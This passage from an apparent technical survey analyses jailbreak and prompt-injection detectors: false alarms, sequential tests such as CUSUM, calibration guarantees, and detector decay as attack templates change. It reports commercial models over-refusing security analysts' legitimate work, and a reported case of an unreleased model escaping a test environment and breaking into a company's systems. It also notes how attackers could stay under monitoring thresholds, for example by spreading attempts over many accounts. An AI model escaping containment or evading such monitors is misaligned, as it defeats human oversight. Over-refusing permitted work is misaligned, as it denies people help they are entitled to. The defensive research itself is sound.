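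The general models mostly distinguished the two, but they had trouble with prompts wrapped in data formats. Some of those wrappers also contain instructions to ignore safety training, which may be enough for a model to flag the whole prompt as harmful. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also flagged nearly a third of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, while Mistral Large 3 flagged 1.4%.

Newer or larger general models tended to raise fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 had about the same detection rate, but Sonnet 4.6 had a false-positive rate of 14.4%, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5. These false-positive rates include prompts that Anthropic's safeguards blocked before the model could answer. If we leave those prompts out, the rates are 3.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 14.2% for Sonnet 4.5, so most of Sonnet 4.6's false alarms came from the safeguards.

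General models are slower and usually more expensive. At the prices Waibl and colleagues used, checking a million prompts would cost about $1,050 with GPT-5.2 and $66 with PIGuard. The jailbreak results come from a single run, and every prompt was clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Borderline prompts would probably raise the false-positive rates of both kinds of system.

### Is flagging the wrapper a mistake?

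A developer could reply that their detector should flag any jailbreak wrapper, even around a harmless request, because the request may be a trial run for an attack. Under that policy, Lakera Guard's 81.9% is a detection rate, and the false-positive rate must be measured on prompts without a wrapper.

BELLS-O includes some such prompts. Its two prompt-injection datasets contain 1,766 benign prompts, of which PIGuard flagged 0.3% on average across the datasets, while catching 92.1% of the injections. This supports the reply, because PIGuard rarely flags ordinary prompts, although it catches only about half of wrappers, which is too few for a detector meant to flag them. The reply is much weaker for Lakera Guard, which at its default settings flagged 14.4% of the same benign prompts and 20.3% of 300 unambiguously harmless prompts from another part of the benchmark.

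The comparison also depends on what the labels measure, because each kind of system did best when the labels matched what it was asked or trained to detect. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models about harm, which their labels also measure, whereas the dedicated detectors were trained to recognise attacks. On prompt injection, where the labels instead mark attacks, even those with harmless payloads, the ranking reversed, and no general model caught more than 69.2% of the attacks.

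The effect of the policy choice depends on how common harmless wrappers are. Suppose 1% of benign prompts have one, and PIGuard flags 58.5% of those and 0.3% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate would be about 0.9%, and two thirds of the false alarms would come from that 1% of prompts. With one attack per thousand prompts and a detection rate of 72.7%, about 8% of its alarms would be attacks. If harmless wrappers were ten times rarer, the overall false-positive rate would fall to about 0.36%, and the share of alarms that are attacks would rise to 17%.

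### What false alarms cost users

When a model refuses a harmless request, the user can sometimes rephrase it or explain the context. Shire and Kim point out that a block by a detector in front of the model is final, because the model never receives the prompt. The user can still try different wording, but attackers also do this, so a system that watches accounts may count the retries against the user.

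False alarms probably affect security professionals more than most people, since their work involves malware, exploits and attack techniques. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security group Talos, Bianco (2026) complained that commercial models refuse to decode malicious software or explain a working exploit. Each refusal means an analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack.

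Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bianco says the commercial model Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate the break-in. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open model the company could run itself, delayed the response, and most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

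The example shows that false alarms can do serious harm, but not how often they do. Bianco gives no refusal rates and wasn't describing his own organisation's incident. He also doesn't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a detector, and only the blocks count as false positives here. He advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

He also argues that refusals slow defenders down more than attackers, who can use open models with few restrictions. The strength of this argument depends on how far open models are behind commercial ones. Bianco thinks they have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, blocking a request on a commercial model prevents less harm than it used to, but a false alarm hinders defenders as much as before. The case for strict blocking is stronger for requests where the best commercial models are still far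 ahead.

A developer can reduce these false alarms by writing exceptions into the training data, as Anthropic did with its list of permitted chemistry. It could also use a higher threshold for customers whose profession it has checked. This is statistically justified if attacks are rarer among those customers, but it helps only people who can prove what they do, and someone using a stolen account would get the same higher threshold.

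### Blocking, escalating and logging

An alarm doesn't have to block anything. The operator can send the prompt to a stronger check or record it for later. Which action is best depends on the probability $p$ that the prompt is an attack and on what each mistake costs. Write $c_M$ for the cost of letting an attack through, $c_B$ for the cost of blocking a benign prompt and $c_R$ for the cost of a review. If reviews are always correct and cause no delay, the expected costs are

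$$\text{answer: } p\,c_M, \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)\,c_B, \qquad \text{review: } c_R.$$

Suppose a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt. Blocking then does less expected harm than answering whenever $p$ exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. An operator would be right to block prompts that each have an 8% chance of being attacks, even though about eleven of every twelve blocked users would be innocent. Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that blocking is wrong. The ratio of harms may be far above 100 for a working nerve agent recipe and below 1 for a rude poem.

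If a review is half as bad as wrongly blocking a prompt, the best policy is to answer prompts with less than a 0.5% probability of being an attack, review those between 0.5% and 50%, and block the rest. If a review is worse than wrongly blocking a prompt, it is never worthwhile.

These rules apply to each prompt's own probability of being an attack, while precision is an average over all alarms. Prompts that score just above the threshold are less likely to be attacks than that average suggests. In the bell-curve example, when one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate gives a precision of 3.6%. A prompt exactly at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 14, so its probability of being an attack is only 1.4%.

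Escalation helps because attacks are no longer rare among the prompts that the second check receives, making up 8% of them in the first example. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts, and its errors are independent of the first check's. The final precision is then 89%, and the overall detection rate falls to 81%. If the two checks instead tend to make the same mistakes, so that the second flags 10% of the benign prompts it receives, the final precision is 45%.

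Logging an alarm doesn't change the answer the user gets, so an operator can set a lower threshold for logging than for blocking. Abbasi and colleagues designed their detectors for this purpose, with each alarm sending a finished session to an analyst. The detection rate is then the share of attacks found after the session ends, when an agent may already have sent the money. False alarms also reduce innocent users' privacy, because analysts read their prompts. In the first example, an analyst who checked every alarm would read 9,990 harmless prompts to find 900 attacks.

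## Can evidence be added up over a conversation or many prompts?

False alarms accumulate over the turns of a conversation, as they do over a user's prompts. With a false-positive rate of 1% per turn and independent errors, the chance that a detector flags a harmless conversation of 20 turns is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole 20-turn conversation at 1%, the operator would have to lower the rate per turn to about 0.05%. In practice the errors are correlated, because someone who asks one question about poisons often asks several. At a 1% rate per turn, the detector therefore flags fewer harmless conversations than the 18% expected if errors were independent, but the people affected get several alarms each.

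A stricter threshold for each turn is also a poor defence against attacks that spread over a conversation. One such attack, Crescendo, approaches the forbidden subject through a series of requests, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that none of them looks unsafe on its own. But twenty slightly suspicious turns can be strong evidence when a detector adds them up.

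### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a method for this in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. After each turn, the test multiplies the evidence so far by the likelihood ratio of the new turn, given everything before it:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p_1(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{p_0(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}.$$

The test stops and returns "attack" when $M_t$ reaches an upper threshold, or "benign" when it falls to a lower one. For a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, Wald's approximate thresholds are $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, they are about 900 and 0.1. If the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

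A chat operator can't safely use the lower threshold, because a user whom the test has cleared may begin an attack in the next turn. The operator instead keeps updating the product $M_t$ and raises an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$. The chance of ever flagging a harmless conversation is then at most $\alpha$, however long it lasts.

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) bases this guarantee on a property of the likelihood ratio. For a benign turn its average is exactly 1, because

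$$\sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \sum_x p_1(x) = 1.$$

So $M_t$ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. No rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's expected wealth above one dollar. If the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars, the expected wealth is at least $1/\alpha$ times the chance of reaching that amount. That chance is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is Ville's inequality.

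### How many turns does it take?

Suppose that scores for benign turns have mean 0 and scores for attack turns have mean 1, half the gap in the earlier bell-curve example, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A score of $s$ then adds $s - 0.5$ to $\log M_t$. Attack turns add 0.5 on average, and benign turns subtract 0.5. For $\alpha = 0.001$, the alarm threshold is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, so an alarm takes about

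$$\frac{6.9}{0.5} \approx 14 \text{ turns}.$$

(The true average is slightly higher, because the total usually overshoots the threshold.)

A detector that judges each turn separately needs a threshold of about 3.8 for each score to keep its false-positive rate at 0.1% over 14 turns. At that threshold it catches 3.5% of these attacks, while the sequential test catches more than half of them in the same 14 turns.

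Adding up the scores and testing them once, after turn 14, would catch 74% at the same false-positive rate, but by then the model may already have given the harmful answer. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes a compromise in which the operator fixes a maximum number of turns in advance and can then use a threshold below $1/\alpha$ while still checking every turn. If the operator keeps monitoring past that maximum, the false-positive rate may exceed $\alpha$.

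Fourteen turns is too slow for many attacks. A better score, with a wider gap between the means, would trigger the alarm much sooner, because the average gain per turn grows with the square of that gap. With a gap of 2 instead of 1, the alarm would take three or four turns.

### When the ratio is only an estimate

The threshold of $1/\alpha$ keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ only if the ratios are right, and small errors in them compound over turns. If the estimated ratio for benign turns averages 1.2 instead of 1, the bound on the false alarm rate after 20 turns grows by a factor of $1.2^{20} \approx 38$. A rate meant to be at most 0.1% could then be as high as 3.8%.

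Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, avoid this problem by estimating the threshold from data. They monitor AI agents to catch tasks that will end in failure, so their null hypothesis is that the task will succeed. At each step, a classifier estimates the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores so far. To set the threshold, they record the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs and take a quantile of those maxima.

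The threshold should be calibrated on each run's maximum score, because a run triggers an alarm at some step exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold. The same method would work for harmless conversations and for any score, including an ordinary guard model's. By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of harmless conversations cause an alarm needs about 3,000 harmless conversations for calibration.

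### Attacks that start late

The running product works badly when a conversation begins harmlessly. In the example, ten benign turns lower $\log M_t$ by 5 on average, so an attack that starts afterwards needs about 24 turns instead of 14. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this handicap by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right).$$

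CUSUM raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a threshold. On an endless stream of benign turns, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians usually measure its false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of benign observations before one occurs. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, note that if both distributions are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any method with the same average run length. They extend the method to unknown distributions. Their bound on false alarms holds even if an adversary watches the data and decides when the change happens, but their results on delay mostly require stronger assumptions.

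An average run length differs from a false-positive rate per conversation. With a threshold of $\log 1000$, the chance of a false alarm within 20 turns is at most $20 \times 0.1\% = 2\%$, because the evidence can start to build up at any of the 20 turns. To guarantee 0.1% for the whole conversation, the operator can raise the threshold to $\log 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$. An alarm then takes about 20 suspicious turns instead of 14. The six extra turns are needed because the operator doesn't know when the attack begins.

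CUSUM can also run over the tokens of a single prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses it to find machine-optimised suffixes that read naturally, by looking for a sustained rise in a language model's uncertainty about the next token.

### SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply CUSUM to multi-turn jailbreaks. Before the protected model answers a turn, their detector reads its activations and computes a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The running total is

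$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} - \kappa\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. Suppose $\kappa$ is −2 and the alarm threshold is 4. Three turns with risks of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 add 1.15, 1.59 and 2.00, so the detector raises an alarm at the third turn even though no single risk exceeds 0.5.

If the total is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns. It runs eight simulations with user messages drawn from attacks and eight with messages drawn from benign conversations. If the attack messages push the total much higher than the benign ones do, SafeDream raises an early alarm.

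Yan and colleagues measure the lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful answer, rather than the usual detection delay, which counts from the start of the attack.

| Benchmark | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

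CUSUM detects jailbreaks somewhat later but raises fewer false alarms. Without CUSUM, the lead on XGuard-Train rose to 1.49 turns and the detection rate to 93.8%, but the false-positive rate rose to 13.8%.

The lead depends heavily on what counts as a harmful answer. The team had three classifiers label each answer and counted it as harmful if at least two said it was. If one classifier is enough, the first harmful answer comes earlier and the average lead on XGuard-Train becomes −1.53 turns, so the alarm comes about a turn and a half after that answer. SafeDream still beats the other methods under that definition.

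The five guard models in the comparison had negative leads and higher false-positive rates, so SafeDream's advantage over them is clear. Its advantage over TARS, a method that trains the model itself to refuse, is less clear because TARS had a shorter lead but also fewer false alarms (4.2% to 5.9%). Jailbreak studies should compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does in using CUSUM to find where a model starts making things up. In that paper, a learned CUSUM needed 11 to 13 tokens among the cases it caught, against 31 for a simple detector that scores each token separately.

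SafeDream's false-positive rate would probably be higher on real traffic, because GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations and the team regenerated any in which one of the three labelling classifiers flagged a turn. Even at a rate of 7.9%, if one conversation in a thousand is an attack, only about 1% of alarms are for actual attacks.

SafeDream's formula also lets the total creep upwards in long harmless conversations. In a standard CUSUM, benign turns lower the total on average. SafeDream subtracts the benign average, so the amount added on a benign turn averages zero, and the total rises over time because it can't go below zero. If the log-odds vary independently from turn to turn with a standard deviation of 1, the average total is about 1.3 after five harmless turns and 5.1 after fifty. XGuard-Train's conversations average about five turns, so this would hardly be visible in the benchmark.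 A larger $\kappa$ would fix it but make detection somewhat slower.

### Conf-Guard promises to block attacks

The usual calibration limits the false-positive rate but doesn't guarantee a detection rate. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates on attacks instead, so it can guarantee the share of attacks blocked, but it sets no limit on the false-positive rate.

In the version that reads responses, the operator first collects $n$ conversations in which someone attacks the model, and labels the first harmful response in each. The method works with any detector that scores a conversation turn by turn. For attack $i$, let $m_i$ be the highest score up to and including the first harmful response. (The paper uses the opposite sign, so attacks get low scores.) A threshold stops attack $i$ in time exactly when the threshold is at most $m_i$.

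To block a share $\gamma$ of attacks, the operator chooses the highest threshold that stops at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of the $n$ calibration attacks. With 99 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop at least 95, so it is the fifth-lowest $m_i$. In use, the detector scores each new response before the user sees it and ends the conversation if the score reaches the threshold.

The theorem is that if a new attack is exchangeable with the calibration attacks, and the operator chose the score without using any of them, then

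$$P(\text{the conversation ends before the user sees a harmful response}) \geq \gamma.$$

The proof uses the rank argument behind conformal p-values, with "this is an attack" as the null hypothesis. The highest scores of 99 calibration attacks form 100 gaps, and a new attack's highest score is equally likely to fall into any of them. The detector misses the new attack only if that score falls into one of the five gaps below the threshold, which has a 5% chance. This figure already accounts for repeated testing because each $m_i$ is a maximum over turns.

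Small sets of calibration attacks cause problems, just as small sets of benign prompts do. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, even stopping all 15 doesn't meet the condition, so the only valid threshold ends every conversation immediately. With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the share actually blocked has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across calibration sets.

Conf-Guard doesn't add up evidence itself, but the theorem allows any score, so an operator could use a CUSUM total as the score and keep the guarantee. Most of the scores that Zhang and colleagues tested use only the latest turn. Giving Llama Guard 3 the earlier turns as well made it worse on one set of attacks, raising their success rate from 47.6% to 73.1% at a 5% false-positive rate.

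### Do attackers stay exchangeable?

The conversations need to be exchangeable, but the turns within each one don't, so an attacker may change tactics after every answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of drawing attackers at random from a fixed pool and letting each do their best. This produces exchangeable conversations, and a developer could do it by hiring randomly chosen teams of testers.

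Real attackers change tactics as they read about what worked for others. To imitate this, the team calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others, including Crescendo. The guaranteed share held for most of the underlying classifiers but failed for some, such as Llama Prompt Guard 2. This was a mild test, since the same language model wrote the attacks in both groups. There were no violations in the 78 other combinations of dataset, setting and classifier, but the theorem predicts this because their calibration and test attacks came from the same datasets.

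The guarantee also covers only a single conversation. A blocked attacker can start another, and each new attempt raises the overall chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%.

### What the guarantee costs harmless users

The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded at four rates of wrongly ended conversations. The model under attack had instructions to comply with the final request. The score combines WildGuard's output with a measure of how much the new response differs from benign responses.

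| Attacks | 1% false positives | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 75.3% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 19.1% |
| Written by Gemini | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Written by GPT | 6.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

For the attacks written by people, the benign conversations came from WildChat, and both the attacks and the benign conversations were evidently harder to classify. Blocking about 81% of those attacks meant ending 15% of benign conversations, and guaranteeing 95% would mean ending even more. These figures are rough because the test had only 89 attacks and 89 benign conversations. At a 5% false-positive rate, the margin of error on the success rate is about 10 percentage points.

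The new score did help, mostly against attacks written by people. At the 5% rate, 62.9% of those attacks succeeded against WildGuard alone, compared with 47.2% against the combined score. For the GPT attacks, the success rates were 3.8% and 3.4%.

### Testing a batch of prompts

Evidence can also build up across users. Someone who tries a jailbreak from many accounts may never have a conversation that looks suspicious on its own, but the attempts might still change the mix of traffic. A two-sample test checks for such a change by comparing a reference sample $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from a distribution $P$ with a recent batch $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ from a distribution $Q$. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$.

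A common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With $k(x,y)$ for the similarity of two inputs, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent draws. If inputs resemble others from their own sample more than those from the other sample, the statistic is large. To get a p-value, the analyst can repeatedly shuffle the two samples together, split them again at random and count how often the statistic comes out at least as large.

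Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used this test to detect images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. With batches of 50 altered images of handwritten digits, the test detected one standard attack in all 200 trials, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. A subtler attack required 100 images, and an attack that changed about one pixel per image went undetected even with 500. They acknowledge in a footnote that later optimisation-based attacks defeated the approach.

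### How benign traffic hides an attack

Every image in those attack batches was adversarial. In a chat service, attacks are a small share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so its distribution is

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon P_1,$$

and the total variation distance from benign traffic is only $\varepsilon$ times the distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$. Take the original bell curves, with means of 0 and 2, and a test that compares a batch's average score with a known benign average. For a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detection, it needs roughly the following numbers.

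| Share of attacks | Prompts needed | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 370 | 37 |
| 1% | 33,000 | 330 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 million | 3,300 |

If attacks become ten times rarer, detecting them takes about a hundred times as many prompts. Averaging the scores works poorly when attacks are rare because most prompts in the batch only add noise. Counting the prompts that score above 3.09 instead would reduce the number needed in the last row to about 700,000, which is still large.

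*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) also treats dilution as a central problem. It proposes a test on a model's hidden states that learns from the data which differences to look for. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

It also found that the jailbreaks fell into two groups, direct requests and requests with elaborate scaffolding. The two groups lie in nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so a detector with one fixed refusal direction can't align closely with both. Benign prompts divide the same way, so the division presumably partly reflects style. The test needs a reference sample without attacks, which is hard to get from live traffic. If the reference contains the usual share of attacks, the test can detect only an increase in that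 share or a change in the kind of attack.

### Who sent the attack?

Grosse and colleagues say the main limitation of these tests is that they can't identify individual inputs. A batch can be clearly abnormal while most of the prompts in it remain ambiguous. In the batch of 33,000 prompts with 330 attacks, an analyst who read every prompt scoring above 2.326 would read about 450 prompts and find about 120 attacks, but miss the other 210. The ICML test provides features that show where in the activations the batch differs. These could narrow the search, but benign prompts can have the same features.

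A harmless change in traffic, such as the start of exam season, can also cause an alarm. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) therefore proposes testing whether new data is substantively worse than the reference, not merely different. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared a safety classifier's latest 100 scores with a fixed reference after every new prompt. This method detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 prompts on average, but the changed streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts, so there were few harmless ones to dilute the signal. On mixed production traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on similar traffic.

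Grouping prompts by account reduces both problems, because attacks make up a much larger share of an attacker's prompts than of all prompts, and an alarm identifies a particular account. Anthropic uses the same idea when it groups flags by organisation each night. But the operator is then running a test for every account, so with a million harmless accounts and a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each, about a thousand would be flagged.

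Sequential tests still work fairly well when many accounts are monitored, because the required evidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts. To expect no more than one false alarm among a million accounts, the operator sets $\alpha$ to one in a million, which raises the threshold from 6.9 to 13.8. In the example with a gain of 0.5 per turn, an alarm then takes about 28 suspicious turns instead of 14. An attacker who uses each account for only a few turns would stay below either threshold.

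## What happens when new kinds of attack appear?

A detector trained on last year's attacks tests whether a prompt looks like one of those attacks. If people invent a new kind of attack, the detector may miss it even though its false-positive rate stays the same.

### Testing against the wrong alternative

An ideal classifier trained on old attacks computes the ratio of $p_{\text{old}}$, their distribution, to the benign distribution $p_0$. If new attacks come from another distribution $Q$, their average log likelihood ratio is

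$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_0(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_0) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_{\text{old}}).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts draws from another. New attacks score above zero on average only if the distribution of old attacks predicts them better than the distribution of benign prompts does. An attack that looks nothing like a benign prompt can still score low if it looks even less like the old attacks.

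Suppose a detector takes two independent measurements of each prompt, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for benign prompts. Old attacks raise the mean of the first measurement to 2 and don't change the second. The best test against them ignores the second measurement and catches 64% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. If a new attack raises only the second measurement, the same test catches 5% of it, no better than chance. Flagging prompts when either measurement is high would catch 53% of each kind at the same false-positive rate, so covering the new attack reduces detection of the old ones by 11 percentage points.

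Some new attack families are similar enough to known ones that a detector can still catch them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers a related task, catching attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. Its detector was trained on all but one attack family at a time, and it caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in each of the four omitted families, with no false positives. The jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested were far less consistent across families and missed nearly all attacks in some of them.

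### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Most collections of jailbreak prompts have no dates, so they can't show how quickly a detector goes out of date. Piet and colleagues assembled a collection that runs from February to December 2023. Their main source was JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable templates and voted on them. The team recovered 188 archived copies of the site and estimated how many votes each of 76 templates had on each day.

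They then simulated ten attacks a day. Half the time, on average, they drew templates in proportion to their votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known. Otherwise they drew templates in proportion to how fast they were gaining votes, to imitate people who follow the latest methods. They gave the attacks different harmful requests, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests. About 900 further jailbreaks came from online forums, and 19,650 benign prompts came from WildChat. (WildChat also contained 54 jailbreaks, which the team found by reading the 1,200 prompts that had produced toxic answers.)

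At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Detection would probably have declined more steeply if the later attacks had all been new, but popular templates keep their votes and so reappear in later months. The collection leaves out multi-turn attacks and templates that work for only one request.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

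Having people label every new prompt each week would be far too expensive for live traffic. Piet and colleagues instead used the current detector to label each week's new prompts, added them to the training data as if the labels were correct, and trained a new detector. Over the whole period, this raised the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 95.8% to 99.7%, as high as with human labels.

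The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. The table gives detection rates for different amounts of this initial data, at a 0.3% false-positive rate.

| Initial human labels | Retraining | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 96.9% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 99.8% |
| One week | None | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 95.6% |
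| One week | Every two months, own labels | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% |

With one week of human labels, retraining every two months was no better than never retraining. To save computation, one detector was trained on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about, but it detected 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly below the 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained.

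Self-labelling works when attacks change in small steps. The old detector recognises a slightly altered template, which is added to the training data so that the new detector can recognise the next alteration. This fails when a new attack differs too much from earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, which were absent from their data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. Retraining on the detector's own labels could make things worse. If it catches 10% of a new family and labels the rest benign, the next version learns to give that family a score of about 0.1, the share labelled as attacks.

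### Putting other requests into the same template

To catch such jumps, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a template does instead of how it looks. The detector first checks whether the model's answer was harmful and ignores the prompt if it wasn't. GPT-4o mini then separates the template from the request. The detector puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to Mistral. The detector raises an alarm if at least five types of harm appear in the answers.

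The test uses ten types of harm because a long story may lead Mistral to ignore the new request and continue with the original subject. All ten answers would then contain the same type of harm, so the count of harm types would be one. If Mistral refuses the new requests, the count is zero. Only a template that works for many requests should reach five.

At a 1% false-positive rate, this monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the retrained detector. But it did much better than that detector on the two unfamiliar attacks.

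| Unseen attack | Monitor | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

The detector missed the other jailbreaks mainly because GPT-4o mini couldn't separate the template from the request when part of the prompt was nonsense. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because they stop working when the request changes. Some false alarms occurred because Mistral sometimes answers harmful requests that contain no jailbreak.

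When attacks are rare, most alarms at a 1% false-positive rate are false, so the monitor is better suited to finding candidates for human analysts to review than to automatic blocking. Piet and colleagues suggest that the analysts could add confirmed attacks to the main detector's training data.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar update loop for a small guard model in production. The system monitors live traffic for unfamiliar jailbreaks and for harmful subjects that the guard doesn't cover, and each confirmed case starts an update. The experiments cover three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects found during six rounds of updates. The paper also notes that the usual benchmarks don't grow as new jailbreaks appear, so a guard can score well on them and still miss later threats.

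### Training with no jailbreak prompts at all

Another approach is to train on something that changes less than the templates do. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of the same name on ordinary benign prompts and undisguised harmful ones. They tested it on harmful prompts disguised with AutoDAN, Adaptive Attack, or CodeChameleon, which hides requests in programming tasks. The detector can work only if the disguised prompts still resemble undisguised harmful ones inside the model.

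Alert reads activations from the fourth layer. Inside each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers from its input $x$ and multiplies them element by element:

$$h = (W_c x) \odot \sigma(W_g x),$$

where $W_c$ and $W_g$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ here is the layer's activation function. A sign of harm that is strong in one list but weak in the other can disappear in the product, so Alert classifies the two lists separately and averages the results. It also gives less weight to tokens whose activations are far from those of ordinary text, because these are more likely to belong to the disguise than to the request.

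Most of the improvement came from reading the two lists. On AutoDAN prompts for Llama 3, a classifier using the fourth layer's usual activations was 49% accurate. Using the two lists raised this to 94%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 98%.

Lin and colleagues compared Alert with five earlier detectors, whose thresholds also had to be set without examples of jailbreaks. Three were Gradient Cuff, GradSafe and Free Jailbreak Detection. The other two were JBShield, which compares activations with directions linked to safety, and Self-Examination, which asks a language model whether a prompt is harmful. The table gives average accuracy over three attacks and three sets of requests. About half the test prompts were attacks, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

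| Detector | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 50.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| GradSafe | 59.1% | 55.1% | 52.6% |
| Self-Examination | 51.8% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Gradient Cuff | 74.2% | 79.5% | 25.6% |
| Free Jailbreak Detection | 75.8% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
| Alert | 96.3% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

JBShield and Self-Examination both had accuracy near 50%, but for opposite reasons. Their F1 scores show that JBShield flagged almost nothing and Self-Examination flagged almost everything. Some of these detectors might have done well with another threshold, but accuracy at a single threshold can't show whether the detector's score or the threshold caused the errors.

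Alert's lead is large, but its test was easier than a new attack would be, because the team chose the fourth layer partly by studying prompts from AutoDAN, one of the test attacks. This overlap probably isn't the main reason for the results, since Alert did at least as well on the other two attacks as on AutoDAN in nearly every test.

The false-positive rate is a bigger concern. Judging from its accuracy and F1 score on XSTest prompts with Llama 3, Alert caught all 40 attacks but also flagged 3 of 39 benign prompts (7.7%). Those benign prompts were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms, but 39 prompts are too few to show whether the rate would be acceptable.

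### Confident misses

If a detector were at least unsure about unfamiliar attacks, the operator could send those cases to a person or a stronger model. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether detectors are unsure in such cases for prompt injection, a related task. It tested ProtectAI-v2, both versions of Prompt Guard 2, and Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model used as a detector.

Biswas set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on one collection of short prompts and kept it fixed. The new data included ordinary jailbreak prompts and documents with hidden instructions that change what the model does, such as an instruction to answer in another language. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the false-positive rate.

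| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Hidden instructions | AUROC, hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
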